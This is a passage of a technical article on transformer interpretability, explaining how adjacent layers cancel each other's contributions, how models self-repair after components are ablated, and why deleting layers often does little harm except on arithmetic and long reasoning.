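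**Training produces the opposition between adjacent layers.** A checkpoint of OLMo 7B from 5% of the way through training showed no consistent opposition. By 21%, after roughly half a trillion tokens, it had appeared in the middle of the network, and it then strengthened and spread to more layers. Two OLMo 2 models developed the same way.

**Corrections are more common at some tokens than at others.** Llama 3.1 8B has 31 pairs of adjacent layers. On average, about 12 of them showed a correction at a line break, compared with fewer than 8 at the word "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation also had high counts. The token that marks the beginning of a text had none. Counts rose by about one for every 1,000 tokens of context, so corrections may be related to interpreting a token in its context.

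MLP blocks do most of the correcting. Their outputs opposed those of both the preceding attention block and the preceding layer's MLP block. Attention blocks' outputs opposed those of earlier MLP blocks but tended to align with one another.

### Does one layer respond to the other?

Two layers could write opposing vectors without either one affecting the other. To test this, Patrawala and colleagues changed how much of layer i's contribution, a, the next layer received:

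    input to layer i+1 = (stream before layer i) + (1 + α) · a

The input to layer i+1 is normal at α = 0, contains twice layer i's contribution a at α = 1, and contains none of it at α = −1. As α rose from −1 to 1, layer i+1 opposed a more strongly, and the cosine similarity changed almost linearly, so layer i+1 must be responding to what layer i wrote. When α increased much further, the opposition began to weaken.

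When a was removed (α = −1), some layers, especially early ones, wrote along a instead of against it, partly replacing what was missing (a form of self-repair). But the model never receives input without a in normal use, so this response may come from a different mechanism.

The researchers then looked at which parts of a the next layer cancelled. They used the layer's Jacobian J: a small change Δ in the input changes the stream after the layer by about Δ + JΔ. Whether the response opposes the change depends on the sign of Δ · JΔ, and this number stays the same if J is replaced by its symmetric part, (J + Jᵀ)/2. The symmetric part has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue λ that gives the response along that direction:

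| Eigenvalue λ | Remains along that direction after the layer |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0% of the change |
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 150% |

For 50 cases with a correction and 50 without, the researchers selected the fifty directions in which a was largest. When there was a correction, the eigenvalues clustered around −1 and 0.5, which means the next layer fully cancelled some parts of the contribution and strengthened others. Without a correction, they clustered around 0.

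These fifty directions held only a little over 15% of the squared length of a, so they don't show what happens to most of it. The eigenvalues also don't measure what the layer writes in other directions. A layer could erase information from one direction and write it to another, much as Oskin describes for input tokens.

Blocks' inability to detect the length of the stream may not explain the pattern. It could lead a layer to write too much, so that the next layer had to trim the excess, but trimming would shrink the whole contribution instead of cancelling selected parts. The pattern also persists in Gemma 2, which normalises each block's output as well as its input, and in OLMo 2, which no longer normalises the input.

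Patrawala and colleagues propose that a layer writes several candidate interpretations and the next layer removes the wrong ones. In the number "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at the token "202", and the next might use the context to keep only one. They call this "propose and reject" and say they did not test it. This hypothesis would help explain why corrections come so soon. If the purpose of erasing information were only to free up space, it could happen after several later layers had used the information.

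### What reaches distant layers

An average similarity of −0.2 is compatible with very different fates for different parts of a contribution. In this invented example, layer i writes equally in four directions. The next layer cancels one of them, strengthens another, and adds something new that does not depend on layer i:

| Direction | Layer i adds | Layer i+1 adds | Total | Total if layer i is skipped |
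|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The cosine similarity between the two contributions is −0.2. Layer i's contribution along direction 1 lasts for only one layer, so from layer i+2 onwards the stream along that direction is the same whether or not layer i ran. Any direct influence layer i has on distant layers comes from directions 2 to 4, and dilution gradually weakens that influence.

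Direction 1 can still affect later layers indirectly. Layer i+1 reads it before cancelling it, and may write something based on it in another direction. An attention head in that layer can also copy the information to a later token, where it remains after the original is cancelled. Skipping layer i would remove those copies too.

How long a block's output lasts therefore probably differs between model families. Much of the most detailed evidence for long-range mechanisms, including the circuit for choosing between two names, comes from GPT-2 small. Adjacent layers in GPT-2 do not show this pattern of correction, so a block's output may last longer there than in Llama or Gemma.

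## Why does removing an important block often change the output less than expected?

Removing a block that adds 1 to the correct token's logit often lowers that logit by much less than 1, because later components change what they add and normalisation rescales what remains. Researchers call this self-repair.

### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda define self-repair for a single token's logit as

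    self-repair = change in logit − change in the component's direct effect

Suppose an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Ablating the head reduces this contribution to 0, but the logit falls by only 0.2. Self-repair is the change in the logit minus the change in the direct contribution, which is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the logit falls by 0.8 instead, the result is −0.3, which Rushing and Nanda regard as downstream breakage. Self-repair is the same quantity as the indirect effect, with the effect of normalisation included.

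In Rushing and Nanda's simplest example, one component adds x to a logit and a later component responds by adding −0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. Removing the first component also removes the later one's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, although the direct effect falls by x. The difference of 0.7x is the self-repair, but no component has taken over the missing one's function. The later component was partly cancelling the first one's effect, and Rushing and Nanda call its response "anti-erasure".

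A backup that starts working only after the removal can produce the same number. With x = 1:

| | Counterweight | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| First component adds | 1 | 1 |
| Later component adds, intact | −0.7 | 0 |
| Logit, intact | 0.3 | 1 |
| Later component adds, after removal | 0 | 0.7 |
| Logit, after removal | 0 | 0.7 |
| Change in logit | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Self-repair | 0.7 | 0.7 |

### From backup heads to the Hydra effect

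*Interpretability in the Wild* reported an early case of this in GPT-2 small. After the researchers removed the name mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output, other heads did more of the copying. They called these other heads backup name movers.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* measured how much this protects the answer. Removing three name movers lowered the logit difference between the correct and the wrong name only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers froze the backups at their intact outputs, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

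Some of the repair in this task comes from head 7 of layer 10 in GPT-2 small, which McDougall and colleagues (2023) studied in *Copy Suppression*. This head lowers the logit of whatever token the model is currently predicting, if that token has already appeared in the text. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly by that layer, so the head suppresses "Mary" less.

McGrath and colleagues found both kinds of response in the removals described earlier. They used a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and factual prompts from the Counterfact dataset. In their examples, removing one attention block made the attention block in layer 20 contribute more to the top token's logit. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less after the removal.

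The researchers repeated this for every layer on all 1,209 prompts. For each removal, they added up the changes in the direct effects of all later blocks and compared the total with the removed block's direct effect:

- In the middle layers, the later blocks together restored about 70% of the lost logit. For all layers past layer 13, the repair was incomplete on average.
- The relationship was closest at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. This describes how predictable the response was, not how large it was. A response that always restored exactly 10% of the loss would explain 100% of the variance.
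- For removals in earlier layers, later attention blocks supplied more of the response. At layer 23, almost all of it came from MLP blocks that eased their opposition.
- For the earliest and the last layers, the relationship was weak. Early blocks have little direct effect to restore, and the last ones have few blocks after them.

*Interpretability in the Wild* suggested that backups develop because of dropout during training. But the Chinchilla model developed them without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary. McGrath and colleagues found this puzzling, since nobody removes blocks in ordinary use and protecting against it seems to waste parameters. They speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would make robustness useful.

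### Partial and noisy repair

Rushing and Nanda tested whether self-repair also occurs on ordinary text and when a single head is removed. They used a million tokens for the Pythia models, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and fewer for other models. Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so for each head the researchers focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers of every model, but it was usually incomplete.

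Self-repair also varied greatly from token to token. Ablating the same head in Pythia-410M sometimes lowered the logit by the full direct effect, sometimes barely changed it, and sometimes raised it. For head 14 of layer 20, the size of the direct effect was almost no help in predicting how the logit would change. The researchers concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have one clear mechanism or follow simple rules.

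One mechanism they found involves small numbers of neurons. They ablated a head just before the last MLP block of Pythia-160M and looked for the neuron that compensated most on each token. In most cases, that neuron lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP block as a whole usually raised that logit strongly, so a block that helps the prediction can still contain neurons that work against it.

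A single neuron can noticeably offset the loss of an ablated attention head. The last MLP block of Llama 7B has 11,008 neurons, yet the one that compensated most restored 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Which neurons compensate depends on the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens where the ablated head's self-repair was largest.

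These few neurons account for only part of what the MLP block does. Around 40% of its neurons also changed their direct effects slightly, and many of these changes cancelled out. Among the neurons that compensated most in Llama 7B, only the top one typically lowered the correct logit in the intact model.

### Ablation as a dose

An ordinary ablation only compares the model with and without a component's output, so it can't show whether a later component switches on at a certain level of damage or responds in proportion to the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the damage in steps and argue that self-repair is a proportional response already built into the intact model.

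The researchers asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claimed fact. They measured the margin, which is the average logit of the correct answer words minus that of the wrong ones. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for more than half of the margin. In Llama 3 8B, the core was a single neuron in layer 18. Replacing this neuron's value with its value from the partner statement reduced the margin, summed over the two statements, from 7.78 to 3.67.

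The researchers then set the core to values between and beyond those it has on the two statements. If the core has the value a on the current statement and a′ on its partner, then

    m = (a + a′) / 2
    Δ = a′ − a
    value at dose λ = m − (λ/2) · Δ

At a dose of 1, the core has its normal value. At 0, it has the midpoint, which carries no information about which statement is present. At −1, it has the partner's value.

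Any replacement value v therefore amounts to a dose of 2(m − v)/Δ. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner:

| Replacement | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| The average, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The partner's value | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −2 | 2 |

In this case, zero ablation pushes the neuron's value on the true statement beyond what a false statement would produce and strengthens the signal on the false statement, so it doesn't remove the neuron's signal.

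Mean ablation is neutral on average if the reference texts are balanced, but a pair with a small difference can still receive a large dose. The largest dose in this study was 5.1. The researchers argue that doses in earlier studies of self-repair varied unintentionally from one text to the next, which would explain some of the noise.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution E of many later neurons and other directions in the weights. They replaced a direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core was at the same dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. Their proposed law is

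    E(λ) = own + γ · λ

Here "own" is the direction's contribution when the core carries no signal, with separate values for true and false statements. The slope γ describes how the contribution changes with the core's signal. The researchers call the direction a counterweight if its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens (negative γ) and a relay if it falls (positive γ).

For one neuron in layer 31 of Mistral 7B, "own" was about −0.39 and γ about −0.40, so it contributes about −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 when the core is neutral, and 0 when the core has its partner's value. An ordinary ablation that happened to set the core to its neutral value would show the neuron's contribution rising by about 0.40, which looks like repair.

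Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero, and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

The researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5. The median error was 9% of the range over which each direction's contribution varied. Depending on the model, the lines explained 65–91% of the variance at the new doses. This is evidence against a sudden switch in most of these directions, because the contribution of a component that switches on would stay flat until the damage reached some level and then rise.

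The test is weaker evidence that the response is exactly linear, because the new doses lay between the old ones. Straight segments joining neighbouring measurements had about a quarter of the single line's squared error, and a quadratic curve had even less. The responses usually levelled off outside the range from −1 to 1, which covers the core's natural values. The response stayed on its line beyond a full swap for only ten of the 68 directions.

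Directions whose input weights better matched what the core wrote tended to respond more strongly, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 between the match and the steepness of the slope. This fits the idea that the response is part of the trained model. But the match did not indicate whether the slope was positive or negative, and it was about as closely related to the direction's contribution in the intact model.

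Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small on the task with names. They swapped the outputs of two name movers, heads 6 and 9 of layer 9, and measured ten known heads in the next two layers. Seven heads fitted the law, all with negative slopes, and five of them were backup name movers. The copy-suppression head had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest. Two of the remaining heads barely responded. The third had a curved response, which became nearly straight when they also swapped the copy-suppression head's output. It had apparently been responding to the name movers largely through that head.

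These results cover a narrow set of cases. The researchers chose 81 directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so the share that fits the law may be quite different among ordinary neurons. Apart from the ten heads, all the evidence comes from one task, measured at one token. The law holds only within the core's natural range. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that a component could be unresponsive in the intact model and switch on only after an ablation, and their results do not rule this out.

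### How much comes from normalisation?

Normalisation can produce self-repair even if no later block responds, because a smaller final divisor scales up whatever remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the ablated head's direct effect is 0.5, and the smaller divisor scales the rest up by a factor of 1.02. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Self-repair is the difference, 0.19, or 38% of the direct effect. Such a small rescaling can offset this much because it applies to the whole remaining logit, which is far larger than one head's contribution.

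Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response in their study to it. The two figures are shares of different quantities:

| | About 30% (2024) | At most 4.5% (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Replace a head's output with its output on unrelated text | Move the core towards its value on the partner statement |
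| What normalisation rescales | The correct token's whole logit | One later neuron's contribution |
| Share of what | The ablated head's direct effect | The rise in that neuron's contribution |
| Where measured | Many heads, on the 2% of tokens where each has the largest direct effect | One neuron in each of three models |

A factor of 1.02 adds 0.20 to a logit of 10, but it makes a neuron's contribution of −2 only 0.04 more negative. The contributions of the neurons Ahmad and colleagues studied instead became less negative and eventually positive, and rescaling by a positive number cannot change a contribution's sign.

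Deletion and swapping also affect the divisor differently. Deleting a vector usually shortens the residual stream, whereas swapping it for another made the stream longer on true statements at large doses in two of the three models. Ahmad and colleagues therefore say their result does not apply to deletion.

The 30% figure is only a rough guide. Rushing and Nanda measured the repair on each token as a percentage of the direct effect and limited it to between 0% and 100%. Without these limits, a few extreme values dominated the average. For example, if normalisation restored 400% of the direct effect on three tokens out of ten and nothing on the other seven, the average would be 30% with the limits and 120% without them.

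The effect of normalisation also depends on whether researchers measure a single logit or the difference between two. Suppose a competing token has a logit of 8. The factor of 1.02 raises the old logits of 10 and 8 by 0.20 and 0.16, so the difference between them grows by only 0.04.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) measured self-repair in the logit difference between two names. In GPT-2 XL, they removed the ten attention heads that contributed most directly to choosing the correct name. Of the 0.97 logits of repair, 0.32 came from weaker copy suppression and 0.51 from other heads and MLP blocks. That leaves about 0.14 logits, or 14% of the repair, for normalisation.

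*Conditional Co-Ablation* froze the normalisation divisors and found that removing the name movers still increased the backups' importance by about 80% as much as when the divisors could change. So at least on the task with names, most self-repair comes from later components.

### Recruitment, opposition or refinement?

Researchers disagree about why later components respond. Some describe recruitment, in which a backup component takes over after the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the later components were already responding to the signal in the intact model, and that ablation only stops them from opposing it. Rushing and Nanda discuss a third explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which many layers each refine the current guess at the answer.

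The backup name movers are the best evidence for recruitment. As a group, they already supported the correct name in the intact model and supported it about three times as strongly after the removal, so the change was not just a weakening of opposition to that name. Their response was also specific to this removal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found 16 other sets of three heads, at similar depths, whose removal did similar damage. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups, which ranked slightly worse than chance.

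Some of the disagreement comes from what "counterweight" means. Ahmad and colleagues use the word for any component with a negative slope, even if it supports the correct answer. For example, one direction in an attention head of Mistral 7B had an "own" value of 0.30 and a slope of −0.08. It contributed about 0.22 in the intact model, and the law gives 0.30 when the core is neutral. Others might reasonably call this a backup. The negative slopes of the backup name movers therefore show that these heads contributed more as the name movers' signal weakened, not that they opposed the answer.

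The slopes may also be too small to explain the whole response, some of which may not follow the law. The slopes of the five backup heads that fitted the law add up to about −0.31, so moving the name movers from their normal value to the neutral one should raise the five heads' combined contribution by 0.31. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the contribution of eight backups rose by 1.11, but the two figures are only loosely comparable because that study zeroed three heads instead of swapping two and measured contributions differently.

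Backups also seem to need changes elsewhere in the network, in addition to the missing output, before they contribute more. Gupta and colleagues deleted the removed heads' output from the input of selected later heads, while every other component still received it. In the Pythia models, the backups' contributions had risen after a full ablation, but they barely changed or fell slightly after this narrower deletion. The copy-suppression heads did respond to the narrower deletion, so they can respond to the missing output directly.

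Under the iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream contains a guess at the final answer, and each layer tends to reduce the remaining error. Suppose a logit should reach 4, an earlier block adds 2, and a later block adds half of the remaining gap. The later block adds 1, for a total of 3. Without the earlier block, the later one adds 2, so the total falls by 1 instead of 2. The later block is active in both cases and raises the logit, as the earlier block does. Its contribution would still decrease linearly as the earlier block's contribution grows, so the hypothesis is compatible with the dose law. It may even explain why training produces such negative slopes.

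Rushing and Nanda offer some evidence for the hypothesis:

- They added a head's own output back into its input. Some heads then contributed less, in proportion to how much the researchers had added, as if the task were already done. Patrawala and colleagues found a similar proportional response between adjacent layers.
- On general text, backup name movers sometimes copy names even when nothing has been removed, so they aren't purely reserves.
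- When the backups received the residual stream that the name movers normally read, they began copying names.

There is also evidence against this hypothesis. Some heads contributed more when they received their own output, which is the opposite of what error correction would produce. Previous-token and induction heads did not seem to be repaired, although the researchers call this observation anecdotal. Other mechanisms depend on specialised heads, such as those that steer attention away from the repeated name, and it is unclear how several layers could each do a little of that work. Rushing and Nanda consider the hypothesis speculative and doubt that it applies to every head.

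No single explanation fits all of these results. The evidence for opposition in the intact model is strong for the copy-suppression head and many of the neurons studied. The backup name movers clearly help preserve the answer, but we don't yet know whether any of them become active only after damage. Measuring each backup at many levels of actual deletion, including small ones, would help settle this.

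### Less repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues compared self-repair across six Pythia models, which saw the same training data in the same order. In each model, they ablated enough of the heads that retrieve the correct name to remove a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits. They then calculated how much of the loss each source restored. Four of the models show how much the results differed (all values are in logits):

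| | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Restored by weaker copy suppression | 0.58 | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Restored by other attention heads | 0.17 | 1.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Restored by MLP blocks | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Restored by normalisation | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Remaining fall in the logit difference | −0.07 | −0.23 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

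In the three smallest models, the repair slightly exceeded the loss, so the logit difference rose. In the three largest, the repair offset between a third and a half of the loss. Weaker copy suppression accounted for most of the repair in the 410M model, whereas a single attention head supplied most of the positive response in the 1B model. Each size comes from only one training run, so some of the differences between neighbouring sizes may be due to chance.

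The 12B model still contains heads that help preserve the answer. When the researchers fixed the outputs of 34 of them at their values from the intact model, the fall in the logit difference grew from 0.58 to 0.88. That increase of 0.30 is much larger than the net response of all attention heads, which was 0.07. Other heads may have responded in the opposite direction and cancelled most of the benefit, but the researchers have not tested this.

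The decline may occur because larger models have less copy suppression to release. In the intact 410M model, copy-suppression heads lowered the logit difference by about 1.1, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model. The four smaller models also favoured the correct name more strongly partway through the network than at the end. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models overshoot and that suppression then corrects the excess. Overshoot and suppression often developed together during training, which fits this idea but does not prove it. The overshoot disappeared when the researchers compared the correct name with all other tokens instead of just the wrong name.

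Self-repair can occur even when nothing is deleted, for example when weights are quantised (stored at lower precision to save memory). When Gupta and colleagues deliberately used a poor quantisation method on ten heads of Pythia-410M, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. With a better method, the share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in the 410M model to 91% in the 12B model. In OPT, another model family, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion. Damage that has little effect on a small model may therefore be much more harmful in a larger one.

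## Why can whole layers often be deleted with little harm?

When a layer is removed, skip connections still carry the rest of the residual stream to the next layer, so that layer's input stays close to what it usually is. Researchers first showed in image networks how much this matters.

### Deleting layers from image networks

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted layers from two trained networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. One was a VGG network, a stack of 15 layers without skip connections. The other was a residual network of 110 layers, most of them grouped into 54 modules that each add their output to a running total, as a transformer's blocks do. Deleting any single layer reduced the VGG network's accuracy to chance. Deleting a single module from the residual network usually made no noticeable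 difference, though deleting one of the few that reduce the image's resolution did modest harm.

In the VGG network, setting a layer's output to zero would erase the image, so the researchers deleted a layer by feeding its input straight to the next one. They had given all layers the same width so that the sizes would match. The next layer then received a kind of input it had never received in training, and no other path through the network could supply the right values.

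### Counting paths

Veit and colleagues explained the difference with what they call the unravelled view. For an input x and three modules, substituting each module's equation into the next gives

    y = x + f_1(x) + f_2(x + f_1(x)) + f_3(x + f_1(x) + f_2(x + f_1(x)))

A network with n residual modules has 2^n paths, as does a transformer with n layers, because each one can be used or skipped. Deleting one module leaves exactly half of the paths, those that skip it. The VGG network has only one path, so deleting any layer breaks it.

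Path lengths follow a binomial distribution: of the 2^54 paths, C(54, k) go through exactly k modules. The average is 27, and more than 95% of paths go through 19 to 35 modules. After d of n modules are gone, the share of paths of length x that remains is

    C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

For the 54-module network, this gives

| Modules on the path | Left after deleting 1 | Left after deleting 10 |
|---|---|---|
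| 5 | 91% | 34% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% |
| 27 | 50% | 0.04% |

Deletion therefore removes mostly long paths, which may not matter much. When Veit and colleagues measured the gradients that reach the first layer during training, they found that almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 modules, which are only 0.45% of all paths. They then trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen modules active at each step, so that it used mainly short paths. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for normal training.

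The researchers concluded that a residual network behaves like an ensemble, a group of models whose answers are averaged, because its error rises smoothly as more modules are deleted. Even so, deleting 10 modules raised the error to around 20%, and deleting 20 severely reduced performance.

The number of paths that survive a deletion doesn't show how much of the output survives. Suppose one module adds 10 times its input and the next adds 0.1 times its input. For an input of 1, the four paths through them contribute 1, 10, 0.1 and 1, for a total of 12.1. Deleting the first module leaves 1.1, and deleting the second leaves 11. Both deletions remove half the paths, but the first removes 91% of the output and the second removes 9%.

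Real modules are also nonlinear, so the paths are not separate models that each make a prediction. The gradient measurements show which paths training mainly adjusts, but a prediction may depend on other paths. The deletion experiments are better evidence than the path count, and their results differ by layer. Half of all paths go through any given layer, but removing a transformer's first layer is usually disastrous.

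### Skipping and reordering layers in language models

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers one at a time from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, and separately swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy. Models with more layers were more robust, and swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one.

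The main exception was the first layer. Without it, the models spread their predictions over many tokens. In Pythia, attention and MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP block receives only the current token, and the researchers regard the layer as an extension of the embedding. Some early blocks also write the massive activations that later attention heads depend on. Swapping the last two layers did similarly severe damage in Pythia but not in GPT-2. Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 is more robust because its training used dropout and its layers are smaller. They offer the ensemble explanation only as a hypothesis.

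Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, rearranged the middle layers of Llama 2 7B in several ways:

- **Skipping** several middle layers lowered scores on most benchmarks gradually.
- **Running them in reverse or random order** did less harm than skipping them, so layers can still contribute when their input comes from an unfamiliar place in the network.
- **Running them in parallel** on the same input and averaging the results also did less harm than skipping, except on GSM8K.
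- **Replacing them with copies of the centre layer** did the most harm, although the model then had as many layers as before.

The parallel test is more informative than counting paths because it cuts every route from one middle layer to another. The model still keeps much of its ability, which suggests that many tasks don't depend heavily on a chain of steps through these layers. The results with copied layers show that the layers still do different things, and that adding the wrong vector can be worse than adding nothing.

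Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, started from the sum of contributions. If a run of n layers hardly changes the direction of the stream, removing it should do little harm. They measured this at the final token with

    d = (1/π) · arccos( h_l · h_(l+n) / (‖h_l‖ ‖h_(l+n)‖) )

which is 0 if the stream has the same direction before and after the run, and 0.5 if the two directions are at right angles. They removed the run with the smallest distance, which was usually deep in the network but did not include the last layer. A small amount of fine-tuning then repaired some of the damage.

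As the researchers removed layers, accuracy on MMLU stayed almost flat and then fell abruptly to chance. The fall came after removing about 45–55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models of the time. Fine-tuning helped MMLU accuracy only modestly. It helped far more with the loss on ordinary text, which then rose slowly and steadily as they removed more layers. The deep layers therefore contributed something that MMLU did not measure.

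### What deletion costs in newer models

Removing many layers without repair substantially harms next-token prediction, even with the best choice of layers. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, divided four models into pairs of neighbouring layers and tested removing every possible set of up to six pairs (up to four in the largest model), about 53,000 pruned models in all. In Llama 3.1 8B, the least harmful way to remove 8 of the 32 layers raised perplexity from 13.7 to 33.6. In Qwen3-14B, removing 8 of 40 raised it from 15.0 to 23.1.

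In each model, three to five of the pairs, usually the first ones, were critical, meaning that removing one of them alone more than doubled perplexity. Among the rest, removing two pairs close together did more harm than the two separate removals combined. This extra harm shrank with distance and was close to zero beyond about ten layers. *No Free Swap* (2026) reports that in a 24-layer model, skipping layer 5 raised perplexity by 5.1%, skipping layer 15 raised it by 5.4%, and skipping both raised it by 11.8%, only slightly more than the sum of 10.5%.

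One plausible reason is that neighbouring layers perform related computations, so each can partly compensate when the other is removed. Su and colleagues still found the extra harm when they replaced each removed layer with its average contribution, so losing a constant vector can't explain it.

As a result, the best set of layers to remove was usually spread out. With six pairs removed from Llama 3.1 8B, the best single run of neighbouring layers gave a perplexity 190% higher than the best set overall. The best choice changed when the researchers filled the gap with a linear map, a matrix fitted to approximate what the missing run would have added. It became a single run, or a run plus a few separate layers, because one matrix can replace a whole run, including much of the interaction within it. With this repair, the best perplexity after removing 8 layers of Llama fell from 33.6 to 22.2.

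The effect of deleting layers also depends on the kind of model. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) studies models for 3D vision and finds that most of the skippable layers come early, just after the image encoder. These layers receive images that have already been processed, so they are not comparable to a language model's first layer. In *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026), removing eight layers from the image model DINOv2 reduced energy use per image by 19.5%, but average accuracy had begun to fall by that point.

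### Arithmetic and long reasoning

Arithmetic and multi-step reasoning are the clearest exceptions to the claim that models can safely lose a middle or late layer. Gromov and colleagues found that GSM8K scores fell with any amount of pruning. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025) removed single layers from Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Removing one of the most critical layers reduced mathematics performance by 60–80%, while the largest drops on factual questions were 10–30%. According to the paper, the same layers mattered in the base models and in further-trained versions, including those trained with reinforcement learning.

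A small error rate can do great damage in a long answer. Suppose a deletion causes one harmful mistake per 1,000 tokens, and the model never corrects any. A 100-token answer would have about a 90% chance of containing no such mistakes, but an 8,000-token chain of reasoning would have only a 0.03% chance.

Length cannot be the whole explanation. When Gromov and colleagues had pruned models write out their reasoning on MMLU, accuracy stayed flat over a wide range of pruning. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, tested arithmetic with questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and scored only the first token of the answer. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B sharply reduced accuracy, although the model had to write almost nothing. In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing layer 23 greatly increased the number of unbalanced parentheses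 in code. News summaries suffered much less.

Fine-tuning did not fully restore these abilities. After losing a quarter of its layers and training on answers from the intact model, Llama kept 91.4% of its performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on tasks that require writing an answer. Shrestha and colleagues also trained all the weights of pruned models specifically on GSM8K:

| GSM8K accuracy | Intact | Pruned | Pruned and fine-tuned |
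|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |

More training might recover more of the lost performance, but a published Llama model with half its layers removed scored only 23.9% on GSM8K after further training on about 94 billion tokens, followed by the same kind of fine-tuning.

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and deleting layers can also reduce how much those tokens help. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) gave pruned models between 512 and 8,192 tokens to reason about difficult mathematics and science questions. Accuracy normally rises with the number of tokens allowed. With two or three layers removed, Qwen3-8B was much less accurate and extra tokens hardly helped, although its MMLU score declined only gradually. Another model, s1.1-7B, lost much of the benefit of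 extra tokens after only one layer was removed. It often found part of the solution and then repeated itself, in one case endlessly restating that 17 divides a certain number.

The evidence on removing one layer from Qwen3-8B is mixed. Wang and colleagues describe a collapse on a competition exam in their introduction, but their detailed results show that the model still benefited from longer reasoning. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* found that models explicitly trained in step-by-step reasoning were more robust on GSM8K than others. GSM8K problems are shorter and easier than competition problems, which may explain part of the difference.

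### Many changed vectors, one unchanged answer

Deleting a layer often does little harm, even though Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a first-half layer changes what many later layers add. Skip connections explain both results. They carry a layer's output directly to distant blocks, so removing the layer changes the input to those blocks. But they also carry everything else past the gap, so most later blocks still receive most of their usual input.

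For example, suppose a layer's contribution is 20% as long as the stream it is added to and at a right angle to it. The streams with and without that contribution have a cosine similarity of 0.98. A later block that reads many directions will behave almost normally, but one that reads mainly the missing direction may do something completely different.

Even large changes in later blocks may not alter the answer. Suppose the logit for "Paris" is 5 higher than the logit for "Rome", and all other tokens have negligible probability. Deleting a layer changes the contribution of each of thirty later layers by half its length, but mostly in directions that affect neither logit, so the gap shrinks only to 4. The probability of "Paris" falls from 99.3% to 98.2%, and a test that checks only the top answer shows no effect. Self-repair can keep the gap from shrinking as much.

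Multiple-choice exams are especially insensitive to deleted layers, because the model only has to score the right letter above three others. In a long calculation, a changed vector can affect the result at many more steps.

### Models with altered skip connections

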